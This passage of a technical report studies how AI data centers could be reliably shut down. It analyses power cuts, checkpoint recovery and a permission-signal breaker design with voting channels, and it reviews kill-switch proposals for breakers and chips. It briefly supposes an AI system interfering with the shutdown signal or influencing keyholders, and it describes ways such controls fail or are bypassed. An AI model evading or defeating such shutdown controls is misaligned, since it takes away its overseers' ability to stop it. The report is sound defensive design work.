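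French state inspectors recorded another battery fire, this one in a lithium battery room at a Global Switch data center in Clichy, near Paris (Inspection des installations classées, 2025). BEA-RI considers lead-acid batteries, the type at Strasbourg, more stable than lithium ones and says they rarely short-circuit internally.

Lithium batteries also make it more important to cut the power quickly. In *thermal runaway*, a battery's own heat drives reactions that produce still more heat. BEA-RI recommends plenty of water for such a fire because water cools the batteries as well as putting out the flames. But firefighters cannot safely use that much water by hand until someone has dealt with the electrical risk, so a slow power cut delays the cooling.

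### How long a full cut takes and who must be there

An emergency power-off system that works and reaches every source can stop a hall in seconds. Strasbourg had no such system, and the substation cut came 52 minutes after the order. The site was safe after 92 minutes by BEA-RI's estimate, or after two and a half hours if the 03:28 entry in its timeline is right. These times come from a single fire that blocked access to some of the equipment, so they may not be typical. Still, anyone planning to shut down a site without a central control should allow hours, especially if people then have to enter or spray water.

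Preparation could greatly shorten this delay. If staff had practiced disabling the generators and the utility had been ready to open the lines remotely, most of the delay at Strasbourg might have been the time the batteries took to run down. BEA-RI recommends such exercises for the site. It also wants data centers to be able to isolate themselves from the grid without an outside operator.

The most important person to have on site is someone from the operator who knows how to disable the generators and isolate the batteries. On the night of the fire, OVH had a guard and two technicians at Strasbourg. BEA-RI credits the company's on-call staff with quickly finding people with the electrical expertise to help the firefighters. That help mattered because the site had no simple way to cut its power, and the fire service had no plan of the site prepared in advance.

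The utility can cut the supply from its control room, but its crew may have no right to touch the customer's equipment. During a fire, the officer in charge must also decide who can safely approach the switches. At an off-grid site, the crew would need someone who can shut down the gas plant instead.

Cutting the power at OVH was slow even though its staff cooperated from the start. If the operator of an AI facility were absent or unwilling to help, an arriving crew would first have to find every generator and battery. If the crew missed one generator, part of the site could keep running until that generator's fuel ran out.

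## AI facilities built with less backup power

Some large AI sites have no generators or UPS for most of their processors, so cutting the utility supply would stop most of the computing almost immediately. Their owners accept this because backup equipment is expensive and a training run can resume from a saved copy. The best-documented example is a Microsoft campus in Georgia.

### Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta

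Microsoft announced its AI data center in Fayetteville, near Atlanta, in November 2025. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, the company chose the location for its dependable grid power, which let it omit standard protections for its GPUs: on-site generation, UPS systems and a second power path to each server. Microsoft describes the result as "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost", meaning 99.99% availability at the cost of 99.9%.

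Four nines, or 99.99%, allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year, and three nines allows 8.8 hours. Microsoft is therefore claiming a tenth of the downtime normally expected at that price. The 53 minutes is close to the Tier IV figure from Turner and colleagues' data, but here staying within it depends mainly on the utility.

The announcement does not specify whether the figure measures the uptime of the electricity supply or of the computers, and without a UPS the difference could be large. If the grid drops out for one second 20 times a year, the electricity is off for only 20 seconds in total, which is better than six nines. But a server's internal power supply doesn't store enough energy to run it for a full second, so the GPUs stop 20 times. If each restart takes 10 minutes, the site loses more than three hours of computing a year and misses four nines.

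Brief voltage dips can stop large computers. FedScoop's *One threat facing the world's fastest supercomputer* reports that raccoons and possums have caused two or three outages at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee by getting into power equipment and making the voltage dip. The laboratory has since put bands around its power poles to keep animals from climbing them.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the site cost $24.1 billion and that its computers draw 636 MW, which works out to about $38 million per megawatt. The estimates rely partly on satellite and drone images. Two of the four buildings were running by October 2025 and the other two by June 2026. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trains models there.

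Microsoft's statement about backup covers only "the GPU fleet", so other equipment may still have backup power. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, notes that Fairwater sites keep storage and ordinary processors in a separate building, which would make them easy to protect separately. *Building AI data centres at half the cost* (Loizeau, 2026) describes how low-cost AI sites commonly reserve UPS units and generators for storage, networking and the software that assigns work to machines. Atlanta's storage and network therefore probably have backup, though Microsoft's announcement does not confirm it.

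The cooling controls probably also have a small UPS, so that staff can monitor the plant and restart it in the right sequence, but the evidence for that is weaker. The main cooling plant needs backup less than it would in an ordinary data center, because in an outage the GPUs would stop producing heat at about the same time as the pumps stopped.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* reports that Microsoft did install backup generators at the first building of the sister site, based on satellite images from September 2025. It's unclear from the images whether those generators supply the GPUs or only the equipment around them.

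### Why a site without backup still has energy storage

Microsoft also installed energy storage in Atlanta to smooth power swings. During training, thousands of GPUs calculate and then wait in unison while they exchange results, so the building's power demand rises and falls. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that training causes these swings across a whole facility, while serving models does not.

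Microsoft uses three methods to reduce swings in GPU power use. Software gives the GPUs extra work when activity drops, the GPUs enforce their own power limits, and energy storage evens out more of the variation without wasting power on extra work.

Smaller machines have had similar trouble. At the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in Berkeley, California, several cabinets switched off unexpectedly after finishing a large job. Liu and Bourassa (2020) explain in *LBNL's High Performance Computing Center* that the sudden drop in power demand had pushed the voltage too high.

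Microsoft doesn't give the size of the energy storage at its Atlanta data center or describe it as backup. The storage might keep the GPUs running through a very short dip in power, but probably not through a blackout.

### Supercomputers did this first

Scientific computing centers have long run their processors without full backup. In The Register's *We don't use UPS* (2014), Chris Samuel, an administrator at a supercomputing center in Melbourne, explains that the alternative would be "huge UPSs and tiny computers". NERSC's managers also decided not to protect running jobs with a UPS or generators, and spent the savings on computing equipment and other priorities. Its UPS only has to keep the file storage and some cooling running until a diesel generator takes over, so that finished results are saved.

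The planners of the Blue Waters supercomputer in Illinois decided to omit UPS and generators after studying the record of the university power plant that would supply the building, according to Data Center Knowledge. Microsoft later reasoned in much the same way in Atlanta.

Other centers protect part of the machine. *HPC supercomputing and traditional enterprise IT facilities operate very differently*, by Brechalov, describes Lomonosov-2, a supercomputer at Moscow State University that has no backup generators. Its UPS covers at least 28% of the computing equipment and all the supporting computers. The batteries last at least 10 minutes, which is enough to cover short interruptions and let the protected machines shut down properly. Brechalov adds that supercomputer customers often refuse to pay for generators.

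NERSC had to shut down its main machine, Cori, twice in October 2019, when the utility PG&E cut power to the area to reduce the risk of wildfires. The Data Center Dynamics magazine feature *How California's wildfires took down supercomputer* reports that backup power kept the network and some file systems on but could not run Cori, which drew 3.9 MW. The staff had about five hours' warning and spent two to three hours shutting Cori down, because a sudden loss of power might have damaged parts. Each time, they needed six to eight hours to return everything to service.

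NERSC lost no data, and most users waited longer for their results. Astronomers tracking short-lived events could not wait, so they moved their work to Amazon's cloud.

### Other AI operators

Loizeau writes that GPU clusters in countries with reliable grids often lack enough diesel generators to carry the full computing load, especially clusters run by *neoclouds*, companies that rent out GPUs. Loizeau puts neoclouds' capital cost per megawatt at about half that of a conventional cloud site. Omitting backup accounts for only part of the saving, because the buildings are also smaller and need fewer chillers. The Uptime Institute also cites Verrus, a Google spin-off whose designs rely on software and batteries instead of generators.

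Meta puts some of its AI computers in tents. SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence Leadership Compute, Talent, and Data* reported in July 2025 that the design had no backup generators, because Meta wanted computers online quickly. *Fast Solutions, Lasting Impact* (2025), an article by Meta engineers, explains that each tent shares one of the two sets of medium-voltage switchgear that supply two older buildings nearby. If the other set fails, the shared one may not be able to supply all three buildings, and Meta would then shut down the tent first.

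Meta had to de-energize one data center after an excavator damaged a power pole. In 2023, another of its sites lost both sets of switchgear when transformers overheated, and the transformers took three months to restore. Other power supplies kept the servers running, but the engineers warn that such a failure would be catastrophic for a tent. Losing a tent can remove about a quarter of a region's capacity, so Meta tries to keep critical services in more reliable buildings. It also rehearses for outages by disconnecting or powering off parts of its infrastructure.

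Cutting the grid supply would not stop every tent, though. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* reports that off-grid power plants supply the tents at New Albany, Ohio. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* shows 12 finished tents in the north of the site that were not yet connected to gas plants there.

*Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas* (Marshall, 2026) reports an analysis which found that 30% of planned data center capacity would use power plants built by the developers themselves, mostly gas-fired. These sites need spare generating units because they can't rely on the grid when one breaks, but they can start sooner. xAI started its Colossus site in July 2024, four months before the 150 MW substation delivered power, according to *U.S. electricity grid stretches thin* (Tom's Hardware). Meta's tents and xAI's generators have opposite effects in a blackout,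 but both let the owner start using expensive chips earlier.

Microsoft is paying for more protection against outages at other sites. At a planned 2.67-gigawatt campus in West Texas, it requires 99.999% reliability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Fortune reports that the developers added engineering time to meet that target, so power delivery will begin in 2028 instead of 2027. IREN is providing four other Texas facilities for Microsoft under a $9.7 billion agreement, and Data Center Map's *IREN Childress Campus* lists UPS systems and diesel generators at all four. Atlanta is therefore evidence that a leading AI company will accept an interruption, but not that the industry has settled on one design.

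### How a training run survives a stop

In each training step, the GPUs process a batch of data, combine their results and adjust the model's weights. At intervals, they save a checkpoint to storage. According to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), Meta's checkpoints contain the weights, the optimizer's state (which helps determine the size of the next adjustments) and the run's position in the training data. Meta usually saves one every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes at about 20 seconds a step.

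After an ordinary hardware failure, the software has to find the faulty machine and replace it. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports that failures with a clear error message take about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to locate. The software then rebuilds the job on working machines, loads the latest checkpoint, which is often terabytes of data, and repeats the training steps done since it was saved.

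A stop can come at any point between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys half an interval's work. If τ is the time between checkpoints and *R* is the restart time, then

expected loss per stop = τ/2 + *R*

plus however long the power stays off. Frequent checkpoints reduce the lost work, but writing them takes time. Suppose that each write pauses the run for a time δ, and that failures come on average every *M* hours. The share of time lost is then roughly

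δ/τ + τ/(2*M*) + *R*/*M*

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second, while the restart term does not change. The total is smallest when the first two terms are equal, which gives

τ = √(2δ*M*)

This is Young's interval. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on fault-tolerant training, traces the method to work by Young in 1974 and Daly in 2006.

For example, suppose a checkpoint takes 30 seconds to write, failures come every three hours, and a restart takes 10 minutes. The best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 30 × 10,800), or about 805 seconds (a little over 13 minutes). Each failure then means repeating 6.7 minutes of work, on average, and spending 10 minutes on the restart. Writing checkpoints takes 3.7% of the time, repeated work another 3.7% and restarts 5.6%, for a total of about 13%.

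*SPARe* also gives a formula for runs in which restarts are the main source of overhead. Using that formula here would lengthen the interval by only about a minute.

Suppose the grid also fails four times a year and each recovery takes seven hours, as it did for Cori. The recoveries would take 28 hours, or 0.3% of the year. The run already loses more than 9% of its time to repeated work and restarts from about 2,900 other interruptions a year. An owner would gain far more from better chips or faster restarts than from backup generators.

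The newest recovery methods help less with a power cut. ByteDance can save the training state at every step with less than 0.9% overhead, and it spreads backup copies across the cluster so a restart doesn't have to fetch one from remote storage. Meta lets replacement GPUs copy the current state from healthy ones. *PHOENIX* (2026) describes a system that swaps in replacements without restarting the whole job. But copies held only in memory disappear when the whole site loses power. The run then has to restart from the last checkpoint in permanent storage, a kind of checkpoint Meta keeps for full reboots. With 33 minutes between those checkpoints, a cut that stopped 100,000 GPUs would lose about 28,000 GPU-hours of work on average.

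### How often large runs already stop

A training run fails more often as it uses more machines, because in ordinary synchronous training one broken GPU stops all the others. The table compares Meta's figures at three sizes. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) gives the counts for Llama 3, a 2024 model, and the other two rows use figures from Salpekar and colleagues. The calculations assume eight GPUs per server.

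| Run | GPUs | Average time between interruptions | Interruptions per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 3.8 |
| Later Meta run | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 2.3 |
| Meta's estimate for a larger run | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 6.4 |

Wan and colleagues quote 2.78 hours for Llama 3, which probably includes planned stops as well as the 419 unexpected ones.

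Meta's hardware seems to have become more reliable between the two completed runs, but its estimate for 100,000 GPUs assumes a much higher failure rate. At the rate of the 32,000-GPU run, a 100,000-GPU cluster would fail about every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The run used 32,000 GPUs and spent 95% to 97% of its time training. The list of 678 unexpected interruptions has no category for a loss of building power, though a few such losses may be counted under other headings such as "System Reboot". GPU memory chips were the most common cause, with 155 interruptions, while cooling systems caused two.

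At 100,000 GPUs, restarting everything takes up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that leaves 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time. Meta divides the cluster into groups that each hold a complete copy of the model, so the others can continue while one recovers. In a single test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall to 3 minutes, which would raise productive time to 80%. Meta places the groups in different buildings, so a power cut to one building might not stop the whole run.

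ByteDance reports 97% productive time for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* puts the overhead of checkpoints alone at 12% to 43% of training time at scale, which looks too high given ByteDance's result.

Engineers also stop training runs on purpose. Over three months, ByteDance recorded 9,582 manual restarts for changes to code or data, about 17% of all incidents. One 10-day job on 1,000 GPUs consisted of 28 runs. Teams that train models already have the software and routines to deal with a stop, whatever causes it.

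### Why serving users is different

A checkpoint can't make up for the answers that users miss while a served model is down. The operator can send new requests to another site if one has spare capacity, but requests in progress may fail.

*Resiliency Requirements for AI training Deployments* (O'Neil, 2025) summarizes an Uptime Institute discussion among data center managers from ten organizations. The managers agreed that resilience becomes more critical once a trained model serves customers. Training, by contrast, is a batch process that happens before the model brings in any revenue.

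The same summary warns that if a whole site goes down, "the model can be lost" and training may have to start over. That should happen only if no usable checkpoint survives, which is a good reason to protect checkpoint storage and keep a copy elsewhere. The summary's warning about maintenance is stronger, because a site that can't be serviced while running could lose weeks to one required shutdown, and checkpoints can't recover that time.

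Loizeau expects time-critical uses to grow, so that some low-cost sites will need refits. An AI facility that shuts down when the grid fails today could therefore have a UPS and generators in a few years if its owner finds better-paying work for it.

### Restarting when the power returns

These sites stop when the grid fails as a side effect of saving money on backup power, and they restart as soon as power returns and their equipment is ready. Recovery software is designed to make the restart quick. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on training performance, describes how a scheduler can detect a failed job, reassign machines to it, and restart the training processes from the latest checkpoint. Backup power for storage and networking keeps that checkpoint safe and accessible.

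The GPUs in Atlanta would therefore lose power in a blackout, but they would not be in a halted state, because they could restart automatically. Returning Cori to service took hours of skilled work, but only because the machine was hard to start. To keep the processors off after the grid recovers, a site would also need a device that holds their breakers open until an authorized person resets it.

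## A design that halts when a permission signal is lost

Many rooftop solar panels in the United States already run only while they receive a permission signal. A panel in sunlight stays live even after someone disconnects the building from the grid, which endangers firefighters on the roof. The National Electrical Code therefore requires solar systems on buildings to shut down within 30 seconds after someone operates the shutdown control.

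*Communication Signal for Rapid Shutdown* (2021), a specification from the solar trade group SunSpec Alliance, describes one way to comply. A transmitter repeats a coded "permission to operate" signal about once a second until someone operates the control. According to the group's *SunSpec Rapid Shutdown Prior Art Synopsis 2021* (2021), a receiver at each panel holds a switch closed while it detects the signal, and the switch disconnects the panel when the signal stops. This equipment is on the market. SMA's *Rapid Shutdown Equipment*, part of a manual for solar inverters, describes an inverter that sends the signal to the panels through their power cables.

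An AI facility could copy this de-energize-to-trip principle, but not every detail. The panels restart within 20 seconds of the signal's return, even if nobody is there. A receiver also doesn't have to shut down its panel when it picks up several permission signals at once, so stray signals from a neighboring system might keep the panel running.

### From the signal to the breakers

The design below is an original example that combines standard parts. No company is known to have built it, and its times and failure rates are assumptions. It uses the 10 MW hall from the earlier examples, with two complete sets of power equipment, A and B. Suppose the hall has 80 racks in eight rows, and each row has one breaker on its A supply and one on its B supply.

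1. A shift supervisor turns a key at a staffed desk in the building. The key restarts three timers, each of which runs for 12 hours.
2. While a timer is running, it sends coded pulses to the hall along its own wires.
3. In the hall, each of three receivers holds a relay closed while its pulses keep arriving.
4. The relays feed current to the undervoltage releases, the coils that hold the row breakers closed. The current flows as long as at least two of the three relays are closed.
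5. If the pulses stop, each receiver immediately warns the training software to save a checkpoint. It keeps its relay closed for another three minutes.
6. The relays then open, the coils lose their current, and springs open the breakers. Every rack loses both its supplies.
7. The breakers have no motor that could close them from a distance. Once permission returns, a person has to unlock the panels and close each breaker by hand.

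Staff renew the permission every eight hours, at the change of shift, so a forgotten renewal sets off four hours of alarms before anything stops. If supervisors forgot one renewal in 1,000, they would miss about one a year, and without those four hours each miss would stop the hall. The drawback is a slow response when nobody acts. If everyone left the building, the computers would run for another 4 to 12 hours. Anyone who wants to stop them sooner can turn the key to "off", which ends the pulses at once.

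The coded pulses also protect against wires touching in a damaged cable, which is the main weakness of an ordinary undervoltage circuit. Such contact can produce a steady voltage but not a coded pulse.

Three minutes is enough to finish a 20-second training step and spend 30 seconds writing a checkpoint, with time left for slow storage. A sudden cut would lose about 16 minutes of work on average at Meta's usual checkpoint interval. The delay also lets a site that serves users redirect their requests, and lets the hall reduce its load gradually to protect the grid. The receivers do not wait for the software to report that it has finished, because a crashed program could then postpone the stop forever.

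A separate button breaks the coil current directly. It is for emergencies where a three-minute wait is too long, such as when someone is touching a live part or an AI system is doing serious harm.

The control circuit gets its power from a battery-backed supply upstream of the row breakers, so an ordinary blackout does not trip the hall. If the supply were downstream, the hall could not restart after a shutdown, because the circuit must have power before the breakers can close, and it would get that power only through closed breakers. The SunSpec Alliance's specification describes the same deadlock in solar systems that have no other source of power. It solves this by letting the panels supply a small standby current while they are shut down.

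### Where to cut the power

The signal could act in several places, including the row breakers. The table compares these places for the same hall, assuming each UPS module has its own output breaker.

| Place to cut | Devices to open | When the processors stop | What can still power them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility feed | 2 | After 12 hours or more, when the generators run out of fuel | Generators, UPS batteries and any rack batteries |
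| UPS output | 20, plus any maintenance bypass | Within a second | Any rack batteries, for up to a few minutes |
| Row | 16 | Within a second | Any rack batteries, for up to a few minutes |
| Rack | 160 | Within a second | Any rack batteries on the server side of the switch |

Cutting the utility feed requires the fewest devices but does not stop a hall with backup power. It would work almost immediately at a site like Microsoft's in Atlanta, where the processors have no generators or UPS, but it would also cut power to the rest of the building, including the lights, pumps and locks, unless they had their own backup.

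Cutting power at the row is the best compromise. The row breakers are downstream of the generators, the UPS and both kinds of bypass, and there are few enough of them to inspect and test. Batteries inside the racks would keep the servers running for a few minutes after the breakers open, so the owner would have to leave those batteries out or run each battery shelf's output through a switch that the same signal holds closed.

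Rack switches allow a narrower stop, which could matter in a hall with several tenants. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend looking for the least disruptive action that will halt an incident. But with more switches, at least one is more likely to stay closed when it should open. If each has a 1% chance of sticking this way, the chance that at least one of 160 sticks is 80%. For 16 row breakers it is 15%, which is still too high because a single stuck breaker keeps ten racks running.

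A second breaker in series on each row supply would help, because the row then stays on only if both breakers on a supply fail to open. Many halls already have a breaker at each end of the cable to a power distribution unit, so the owner may only need to add coils. A breaker that opens by mistake does little harm in this layout because the servers keep running on their other cord.

### What stays on

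The shutdown has to cut power to every computer that could run or restart an AI model. Storage servers and network switches lose power along with the GPUs, since they contain ordinary processors that can run software. The checkpoint is already on the drives when the power is cut. If the storage is in a separate building, that building needs its own breakers controlled by the same signal.

Everything else stays on, using circuits that branch off before the row breakers:

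- The cooling pumps carry away the heat left in the racks and keep water from freezing in the pipes. The UPS and battery rooms also need cooling, because their equipment is still live.
- Fire detection and suppression stay on, as does the lighting, because people may have to enter the hall soon after it stops.
- Locks, cameras and alarms protect a building full of expensive chips. They also control who can reach the breakers.
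- The trip system keeps its own records of every renewal, lost signal, test and reset, on a device that the hall's computers cannot reach.

Such records might have shortened the 84-minute delay at the New York subway's control center. With a log of which contact opened first, staff could tell within minutes whether permission had been withdrawn or a wire had broken.

The permission system leaves the cooling, the UPS and its batteries live, so it could not replace an emergency power-off button where codes require one. Firefighters would still need someone to isolate every power source.

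### Why three channels

Each timer, with its wires, receiver and relay, forms a *channel*. In a hall with one channel, a single faulty part could cause a false trip or keep the computers running after permission has ended. Engineers reduce these risks by installing several channels and combining their outputs by vote. In a *one-of-two* arrangement, either channel can stop the computers. A *two-of-two* arrangement stops them only if both channels trip, and a *two-of-three* arrangement stops them if any two trip.

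The standard approximations use four quantities:

- λ is the rate of hidden faults that would keep a channel from tripping;
- *T* is the time between tests that would find such a fault;
- *s* is the rate at which a channel drops out for no reason;
- *r* is the time it takes to notice and repair a channel that has dropped out.

The chance that a single channel has a hidden fault rises from zero just after a test to about λ*T* just before the next one, so it averages λ*T*/2. A one-of-two system fails only if both channels have faults. The chance of that at time *t* after the test is about (λ*t*)², which averages (λ*T*)²/3 over the interval. A two-of-three system fails if any two channels have faults, and three channels form three pairs, so its average is about three times as high.

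A similar calculation gives the rate of false trips. In a two-of-three system, the three channels drop out at a combined rate of 3*s*. After one drops out, the hall stops only if one of the other two also drops out before staff finish the repair, which has a chance of about 2*sr*. The rate of false trips is therefore about 6*s*²*r*.

The table assumes that, on average, each channel develops a hidden fault once in 50 years (λ = 0.02 a year) and drops out once in ten years (*s* = 0.1 a year). It also assumes that staff test every channel once a year and repair a dropped channel within eight hours.

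| Arrangement | Failure on demand | False trips per year |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | λ*T*/2 = 0.01 | *s* = 0.1 |
| One-of-two | (λ*T*)²/3 = 0.00013 | 2*s* = 0.2 |
| Two-of-two | λ*T* = 0.02 | 2*s*²*r* = 0.000018 |
| Two-of-three | (λ*T*)² = 0.0004 | 6*s*²*r* = 0.000055 |

Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, slides from a Norwegian university course, derives the same formulas for failure on demand, and Ye's *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (2020) derives the same ones for false trips. The international safety standard IEC 61508 has longer formulas, which *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) reproduces. The longer formulas reduce to the short ones if repairs are quick and only the yearly test can find hidden faults.

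One-of-two stops the hall most reliably but causes twice as many false trips as a single channel. Two-of-two almost eliminates false trips but is twice as likely as a single channel to fail when needed. Lundteigen and Rausand show in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that two-of-three does well on both measures because it can tolerate one fault of either kind, whether the fault would cause a false trip or prevent a needed one.

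These figures are far too optimistic because, like the "six nines" calculated for two power paths, they leave out failures with a shared cause. If a fraction β of failures have a shared cause, they add βλ*T*/2 to the probability of failure on demand and β*s* to the false trip rate. The next table uses β = 5%.

| Arrangement | Failure on demand | False trips per year |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.1 (one in 10 years) |
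| One-of-two | 0.00062 | 0.2 (one in 5 years) |
| Two-of-two | 0.02 | 0.005 (one in 200 years) |
| Two-of-three | 0.00086 | 0.005 (one in 200 years) |

Shared causes reduce the expected time between false trips in the two-of-three system from about 18,000 years to 200. They account for 99% of the false trips and 58% of the failures on demand. Adding channels cannot bring the probability of failure on demand below the 0.0005 due to shared causes, so the owner would do better to separate the existing channels more thoroughly.

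Two-of-three voting is still a large improvement on a single channel. A campus with 40 halls would have four false trips a year with single channels, but only one every five years with two-of-three voting. False trips matter for safety as well as money. Ye warns that frequent false trips make operators lose trust in a shutdown system and bypass it, and that each restart gives people another chance to make a mistake.

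The low false trip rate depends on staff noticing a dropped channel within hours. If nobody noticed until the next yearly test, a two-of-three system with the same inputs would have a false trip every 42 years from independent faults alone, based on a formula that fits this case in the refining-industry magazine PTQ's *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024). Each channel therefore needs its own alarm to reveal the kind of hidden half-trip that has shut down reactors. PTQ warns that such simple formulas are only for comparing arrangements, not for calculating a real system's reliability.

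The breakers are more likely than the voting circuit to prevent a full shutdown. With two breakers in series on each of the 16 row supplies and the same assumed failure rates, the chance that at least one row stays on is about 1%. The voting circuit adds less than 0.1 percentage points to that chance. A designer who wants a more dependable stop should therefore spend on the breakers first.

### Testing without stopping the hall

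All these numbers are correct only if the test finds every hidden fault. If staff tested every three years instead of every year, the two-of-three system would be more than five times as likely to fail when needed.

Staff can test the channels one at a time by interrupting one set of pulses, checking that the right relay opens after three minutes, and restoring the pulses. The hall keeps running on the other two channels, though losing a second channel during the test would stop it. Staff can then open the row breakers on side A while the servers run on side B, and later do the reverse. This avoids the problem with an ordinary emergency power-off button, where a full test turns off the computers.

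A hall with only one power path has to stop for the breaker test. The owner could schedule the test for a time when engineers are restarting the training run anyway. ByteDance's engineers restarted training thousands of times in three months. Staff should also let the permission actually expire at least once, and after any major change. Only this shows whether the whole chain works and whether the hall stays off when the signal returns.

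A good test program should regularly find failures. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a part with a failure rate close to the one assumed here fails about one yearly test in 56, so a site with 25 such parts finds a failure about every second year. The example hall has 32 row breakers, so an inspector who sees ten years of perfect results in its records should doubt the tests.

Repairs can also leave a system unprotected for longer than the faults do. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, engineers disconnect both channels of a one-of-two system for a month whenever either needs repair, which makes the system nearly 60 times as likely to be unavailable. In the example hall, a technician who bypassed the whole permission system for one day a year would add 0.0027 to the chance of failure, about three times the risk from the voting circuit. Staff should repair one channel at a time,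 or halt the hall if they have to bypass all three.

### Who should renew the signal

On-site staff can renew the permission most reliably, but they work for the company that loses money when the hall stops. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, thinks this conflict of interest is the main obstacle. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a September 2026 magazine article, he calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" but says companies lack the incentive to use one because a shutdown would hurt their operations and competitive position.

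A regulator would be more independent, but it would need people at the site or a link to it. The regulator could also share the decision with the operator and an independent engineer. Each would hold a key, and any two could renew the permission. The hall could then keep running if one key holder were absent, but a single careless or corrupt key holder could not keep it running alone. Like two-of-three voting among relays, this arrangement is vulnerable to shared causes of failure. If all three key holders rely on the same safety report, an error in it would mislead them all.

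When several parties hold keys, the rule for combining their permissions determines who has a veto. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for controls built into AI hardware, mentions a rule under which a license from any one of several governments is enough to keep the hardware running. That would keep one government from switching off another's computers, but stopping them would require every government on the list to refuse a license. If every government had to approve instead, any one of them could halt the facility.

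Feldgoise and colleagues point out that whoever controls a switch may not be the developer of the technology it stops. In a rented hall, the landlord may own the breakers while a tenant runs the model, so their contract would have to specify who renews the permission signal and who can refuse to renew it.

Software could safely be allowed only to withdraw permission. For example, a monitoring program might end the pulses if it detected an intrusion. It should not be able to renew them, because a fault in the program could then keep the hall running without any human decision.

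There is a strong case for keeping the rest of the circuit simple and off the network. A relay has no software to attack or update, and an inspector can trace every wire. A capable AI system might try to interfere with the signal, and an isolated circuit gives it fewer ways to do so. The system might still try to influence the people who hold the keys, which is a reason to have more than one keyholder.

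Isolation makes the hall harder to stop from outside. A regulator in another city would have to telephone someone at the site and trust them to act. A dedicated line could let the regulator withdraw permission directly, but the designer must decide what happens if the line fails. If the hall stops when the line fails, an excavator that cuts the cable causes a false trip. If the hall keeps running, the remote control is energize-to-trip, and anyone who cuts the cable disables it. A reasonable compromise is to sound an alarm when the line fails and stop the hall if nobody restores the line within a day.

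### Proposals for breakers and power plants

*Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System* (Rosenfeld, 2026), a Substack post, comes closest to the design above. Rosenfeld proposes simple mechanical breakers, with no internet connection, on the power inputs of data centers, internet providers, mobile carriers and large network switches. They would cut the power everywhere at the same moment each week unless the operator at each site had renewed within the previous three hours. Software switches could be used until the hardware was ready, and an international body would set the standards.

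The offline breakers and on-site renewal are sensible, but the rule applies too broadly and sets the same weekly deadline for every site. If operators missed one renewal in 1,000 across 10,000 sites, an average of ten sites would lose power at the same time each week. Some would run telephone or internet services that people need in an emergency. Restricting the rule to AI halls and staggering the deadlines would avoid most of this harm. With a weekly deadline, a dangerous system could also run for days before the breakers opened, unless someone used another control.

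*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes that people keep physical control of a rapid shutdown for all large-scale power generation and distribution, one that nobody can bypass "through cyber means alone". Restarting would require two people to authenticate themselves physically. A data hall could use the same restart rule by fitting each breaker panel with two locks.

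Gruetzemacher also argues that emergency circuit breakers should default to disconnection if something compromises them, which is the de-energize-to-trip principle. He expects such breakers to face little political opposition because stock exchanges, reactors and power grids already have similar safeguards. That seems too optimistic for data centers, whose owners campaigned for years to remove emergency power-off buttons. Gruetzemacher would use automatic breakers mainly for accidents, where a quick reset is acceptable. If an AI system is deliberately resisting control, he recommends keeping the restrictions until people have verified that the threat is gone. The manual reset in the design above can serve both cases, since staff can close the breakers within the hour or leave them locked open for months.

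### Chips that need a renewed license

Other researchers would put the permission check inside the chips. The check could then halt processors that someone had stolen or moved to a secret site, where no inspector could install a breaker.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives the most detailed design. Each chip contains thousands of small "security blocks", and each block controls a minor but essential function, such as routing data. The renewal works as follows:

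1. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authorizer signs a license that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance.
4. Every authorized operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old license. The chip stores only the public half of the authorizer's key, so an attacker who took the chip apart would find no secret to copy. To unlock a chip, the attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100 chip.

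In voting terms, this is close to a one-of-10,000 system, because one block that stops can make the chip's results wrong. A failure on demand is therefore very unlikely, but the false trips add up. If each block tripped falsely once in a million years, a chip would fail once a century, and a run on 100,000 chips would have almost three extra failures a day. Such a run already faces about 80 interruptions a day by Meta's estimate, so its owner could tolerate the increase. A false-trip rate ten times higher would be a serious problem.

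A lost connection or a lost key could do much more damage. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that people have time to restore the connection or carry new licenses to the site on a storage device. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing key, the chips would stop working permanently, so the authorizer would need backups in several places.

Nitzberg, who directs an AI research center at Berkeley, suggests a much shorter interval in Hall's article, with each chip needing a message from the authorities every minute. No person could approve half a million messages a year for each chip, so a computer would have to send them. People would then decide whether to let that computer keep sending them.

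Several proposals differ mainly in what the license measures and what happens when it runs out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a fixed budget of calculations, which an outside authority can renew or refuse. This budget limits the size of a training run, but a lightly used chip could make it last a long time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also allows for licenses that expire at a set time, which suit an emergency stop better because everyone knows when they end.

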